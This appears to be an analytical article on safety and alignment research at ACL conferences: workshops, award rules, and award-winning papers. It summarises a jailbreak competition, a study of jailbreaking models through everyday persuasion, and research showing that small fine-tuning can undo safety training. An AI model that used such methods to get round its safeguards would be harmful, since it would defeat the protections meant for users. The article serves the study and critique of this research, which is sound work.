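Two other workshops deal more directly with chatbot safety. The third Safety for Conversational AI workshop, on preventing harmful responses from dialogue systems, took place in May 2024 at LREC-COLING, which is not one of the association's own conferences. LLMSEC, on how adversaries make language models fail and how to stop them, took place alongside ACL in Vienna on 1 August 2025.

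### Whether the workshop led or followed

TrustNLP first met more than three and a half years before EMNLP announced its safety and alignment area. But five of the workshop's eight papers in 2021 were on explanation, and none was on safety as Gupta and colleagues use the term. Yong and colleagues count 11 safety papers across all \*ACL venues that year.

TrustNLP named alignment as a topic slightly earlier than the main conferences. The original deadline in its 2025 call was 30 January, eight days before EMNLP sent out the call with the new area. A lead of about a week doesn't mean much, especially as ARR had listed red-teaming as a keyword in April 2024. Both sets of organizers were probably reacting to papers that people were already writing.

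The submission counts also give no evidence that the workshop drove the growth. Submissions to TrustNLP fell from 57 to 44 in 2024, while the number of safety papers across \*ACL venues more than quadrupled.

Gupta and colleagues, a group of 13 people of whom 12 have helped organize TrustNLP, think the workshop's topics follow the release of new models. They point to 2023, when robustness, privacy and truthfulness all grew in the first edition after ChatGPT's release. This explanation fits truthfulness fairly well but robustness badly, because none of the six robustness papers has a chatbot in its title, and one is about protecting BERT, a language model from 2018. The proceedings also grew from 8 papers to 28 that year, so more topics were likely to appear whatever the cause. Companies also release notable models every year, so any new topic at an annual workshop will follow one of those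 releases.

They also compared TrustNLP with 2,169 papers on related topics from ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL, and found that the workshop's mix of topics was close to the average for the four conferences. This is good evidence that the workshop is typical of the field. But their chart pools all the years, so it can't show which venue took up a topic first.

The workshops' influence is more visible in the choice of people to run the conferences. Three of the five senior area chairs whom EMNLP 2025 appointed to "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" were workshop organizers: Kai-Wei Chang had helped organize every edition of TrustNLP, Ninareh Mehrabi had done so since 2023, and Leon Derczynski was an organizer of LLMSEC. The program chairs haven't explained why they picked these five, but running a workshop on the subject is an obvious qualification.

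## Safety and alignment papers that won awards

Papers on bias, jailbreaks and alignment won several awards at these conferences between 2023 and 2025, including two of the four best paper awards at ACL 2025. Award committees chose them after comparing papers from the whole field.

### How committees choose

The conference awards policy of ACL sets out the types of award and limits how many of each a conference can give:

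- **Best paper:** at most 0.25 percent of accepted papers, counting Findings, or up to six papers at a conference that accepts fewer than 2,000.
- **Outstanding paper:** 1.5 to 2.5 percent of accepted papers.
- **Area chair's award:** up to one paper per submission area, chosen by the senior area chairs of that area.
- **Social impact and resource awards:** for papers that could do a lot of good, and for valuable new datasets and similar resources.
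- **Theme paper:** an optional award for work on the conference's special theme.

EMNLP 2025 accepted 3,228 papers, so these limits allowed about 8 best papers and 48 to 80 outstanding papers. Since 2024, there have been extra places for papers that stayed anonymous to the public throughout the process.

Under the 2025 procedure in ACL's *Best Paper Committee Chair Handbook*, reviewers and area chairs nominate papers, which should give the committee 50 to 80 candidates. At least two members read the final version of each paper, with the authors' names removed, and classify it as a possible best paper, a possible outstanding paper, or neither. The whole committee then reads every paper that both readers considered a possible best paper.

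Members look for work that is "fascinating, controversial, surprising, impressive, or potentially field-changing", and one of these qualities is enough. They also check whether a paper has obvious harmful uses that it fails to address, which should rule it out. An attack paper can therefore win, but it has to address its possible misuse.

### The winners

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park et al., 2023), a study of political bias, won one of the three best paper awards at ACL 2023. The best theme paper award at EMNLP that year went to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023), which reports on a global competition to find weaknesses in language models.

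At ACL 2024, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) won a social impact award for *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They found that ordinary users can defeat a model's safety training with everyday persuasion. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) won an outstanding paper award for *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which examines whether questionnaires can measure a model's opinions. Intel (2024), whose researchers worked on that paper, announced the award.

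Two of the four best papers at ACL 2025 were *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), and *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, by Wang, Phan, Ho and Koyejo (2025). At NAACL that year, the award-winning papers closest to safety and alignment were *REL-A.I.*, on how much people rely on language models, and *Multi3Hate*, on detecting hate speech (NAACL, 2025).

| Conference | Paper | Subject | Award | Awards of this type |
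|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2023 | Feng and colleagues | Political bias | Best paper | 3 |
| EMNLP 2023 | Schulhoff and colleagues | Attacks on models | Best theme paper | 1 |
| ACL 2024 | Zeng and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Social impact | 3 |
| ACL 2024 | Röttger and colleagues | Measuring opinions | Outstanding paper | 35 |
| ACL 2025 | Ji and colleagues | Alignment | Best paper | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Fairness | Best paper | 4 |
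| NAACL 2025 | *REL-A.I.* | Reliance on models | Best paper runner-up | 1 |
| NAACL 2025 | *Multi3Hate* | Hate speech | Outstanding paper | 10 |

Like the paper counts, the share of awards that went to safety depends on how safety is defined. Two of NAACL 2025's 25 awards went to papers in the table, but neither paper is about making a model safe or aligned, so a strict count would be zero. None of the conference's nine area awards was for ethics. ACL 2025 gave four best paper awards, 26 outstanding paper awards, three resource awards, three theme paper awards and two social impact awards.

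The table gives a minimum count because it has nothing from NAACL 2024, EMNLP 2024, EMNLP 2025 or the 2026 conferences, where other safety papers may have won awards. The ACL Anthology is meant to mark award winners, but its record for the HackAPrompt paper doesn't show the paper's award. ACL's policy is to track the research areas of nominated and winning papers, and those records would give a much better count.

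### Political bias, and how to measure it

Feng and colleagues presented their paper under "Ethics and NLP". They studied whether political slant in training text affects a model's later behavior. They first gave 14 language models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social scale. The models' answers placed them at different points on both scales.

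The researchers then trained copies of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on additional left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. Finally, they trained the copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. The copies trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting hate speech against minority groups, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at spotting it against white people, men and Christians. The misinformation detectors tended to be stricter with sources of the opposite political leaning. A company that filters posts with such a model could therefore unintentionally protect some groups better than others.

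A year later, Röttger and colleagues showed that the Political Compass is an unreliable way to measure a model's opinions. They reviewed earlier studies and found that most had forced models to pick one of the test's multiple-choice answers. When they let models answer freely, the answers changed substantively. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced a choice and worded the statements. Since users seldom give chatbots questionnaires, it's unclear which of these answers, if any, predicts what users will see.

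This criticism weakens the first half of the study by Feng and colleagues much more than the second. A model's position on the compass may depend on the wording, but the hate speech results come from a task with labeled answers and models the researchers deliberately trained on partisan text.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness tests should not require a model to treat groups the same when the groups' situations really differ. Many tests change a person's group and check whether the model's answer stays the same. This makes sense for loans, where a model that recommends a man should also recommend a woman with the same finances. But US law on the military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. Calling a Muslim a terrorist is also likely to do more harm than calling a girl one,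 because it repeats a stereotype about Muslims.

They separate tests of fact, values and association. The draft question tests fact, since anyone can check the answer against the law. How harmful an insult is depends partly on values. A test of association measures, for example, whether a model links nursing with women. A bad score on a test of fact means the model needs better information, but a bad score on a test of values may reflect a disagreement rather than a mistake.

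The benchmark has 16,000 questions across eight scenarios. In some questions the groups call for different answers, and in others they don't. Both kinds are needed to test whether a model can tell these situations apart. On a test with 50 questions of each kind, for example, a model that always treats groups alike would get half the questions wrong. So would a model that always treats them differently, probably because it falls back on stereotypes.

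Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that this ability is distinct from what existing fairness tests measure. They also found that common ways of reducing bias can weaken this ability. If a method amounts to telling a model to ignore group membership, the model may also ignore it in the draft question.

There is also a good argument for equal treatment, which is simple to state and check. A developer who lets a model distinguish between groups has to trust it to do so only when it should, and in hiring or lending, drawing a wrong distinction may be much worse than missing a valid one. Somebody also has to decide the right answers to the questions about values, the same difficulty that Dönmez and Falenska found in alignment research. This makes the factual questions the stronger part of the benchmark, although their answers will need updating as laws change.

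### Why further training can undo alignment

Developers usually align a model with far less data than they use to pretrain it. By 2024, several groups had found that a little further training could remove a model's safety behavior, even when the new data were harmless. Ji and colleagues argue that this happens because models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them.

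Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A compressor saves space by giving likely text shorter codes than unlikely text. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, the ideal code for that word takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Training raises the probability of the words in the training data, so those data also compress better.

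The compression rate γ is the length of the compressed text divided by its original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalized rate. They lay out the possible responses in a dataset *D*ᵢ as a branching tree and cut it off at the depth that the model can learn. If the tree then has *M* endings, the normalized rate is

γ(*D*ᵢ/*D*) = log *M* − γ(*D*ᵢ)

where *D* is all the training data combined. A single model has to use one code for everything in *D*, and each dataset influences that code in proportion to its size.

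The theorem involves the pretraining data *D*₁, the alignment data *D*₂ and a small new dataset *D*₃. Let *k* = |*D*₁|/|*D*₂| and *l* = |*D*₃|/|*D*₂|. As the new dataset grows,

dγ(*D*₂/*D*)/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ(*D*₁/*D*)/d*l*)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. In other words, the normalized rate changes faster for the smaller dataset, roughly in inverse proportion to size. The proof assumes that:

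- *k* is much larger than 1 and *l* is much smaller than 1
- the three datasets are independent of one another
- the probabilities of responses follow the same Pareto distribution in each dataset, with many small values and a few very large ones
- the model trains on all three datasets together

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 billion words and aligns it on 10 million, so *k* is 1,000. Someone then adds 100,000 words of new data, so *l* is 0.01. If the normalized rate for the pretraining data changes by 0.00001, the rate for the alignment data changes by about 0.01 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring (alignment) much further than the stiff one (pretraining).

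The theorem is weaker support for the paper's conclusion than it looks. It assumes that the model trains on all the data at once, but in practice developers fine-tune on the new data alone. The direction of the change is also a problem. Ji and colleagues write that a smaller normalized rate means better compression, but in their formula it means worse, because they subtract γ. In the theorem, the normalized rate rises for both datasets. Taken literally, this means the new data make the model compress the alignment data slightly better, which is the opposite of forgetting them. Reversing the sign in the definition wouldn't solve this, because the proof starts from the definition as printed. The claim that models forget alignment therefore has to rest on the experiments.

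### The experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested for resistance, their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. They trained three models (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on example answers and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers moves it backward, and training an earlier copy on a later one's answers moves it forward. A lower loss means the model fits the answers more easily.

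The table gives the loss for moving between the first and last copies, listing the backward direction first. Alpaca is a set of general instructions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite false answers, and BeaverTails is a safety dataset.

| Data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
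| BeaverTails | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

Going backward was easier in all nine of these comparisons and in the 18 others between neighboring copies, but some differences were tiny. On the safety data, the backward loss was 16 percent lower for Llama 3 but only 1 percent lower for the smaller Llama 2 model. A simpler explanation is that the later copy had already trained on all of the earlier copy's data and more, which alone may have made the answers easier to fit.

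Rebound is the tendency of a model with more alignment training to lose that alignment faster when later trained against it. To test for it, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews from IMDb in one version, and safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails in the other. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behavior.

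This is better evidence than the resistance results, because it shows how quickly a small amount of data can reverse a larger amount of training. Still, a model with a higher score has more points to lose. The scores also measure only sentiment or safety, so a model could match its pretrained version's safety score while behaving quite differently from it.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they reversed the order on the film reviews, training on negative examples and then on positive ones. The title's phrase "resist alignment" is a bit misleading, since the models seem to resist change in either direction.

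Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The only much larger model Ji and colleagues tried, Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters, also showed the effect, but only on film reviews. The effect also appeared with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but again only on film reviews. So the paper doesn't show how strongly a large model would rebound after safety training, or whether other methods of reinforcement learning would hold up better. Ji and colleagues leave open how much the effect grows with size, and how much data is needed for it to appear.

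Bakman and colleagues proved that a single training step can misalign a model, which supports the practical concern without depending on elasticity. Both results matter more for companies that publish their models' weights than for companies that keep control of training, because anyone can train a published model further.

### What an award measures

An award shows that a committee found a paper important or interesting, not that its results are correct. Under the ACL handbook, committee members should check whether a paper gives enough information to repeat its experiments, but nobody has to repeat them. ACL's policy suggests a separate, optional award for papers that reproduce earlier work. A committee member with 10 to 15 papers to read is less likely than someone replicating the work to catch something like the sign problem in the elasticity theorem.

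Awards also favor subjects that people are already discussing. The criteria include surprise and controversy, and chatbots were both surprising and controversial in 2023. EMNLP's theme award that year was for work on language models and the future of the field, so a paper on attacking those models clearly fit the theme. Publicity may help too. The association created the extra places for unpublicized papers to offset what it calls a "publicity deficit", so it evidently thinks well-known papers have an advantage. *Language Models Resist Alignment* had been public for about a year when it won.
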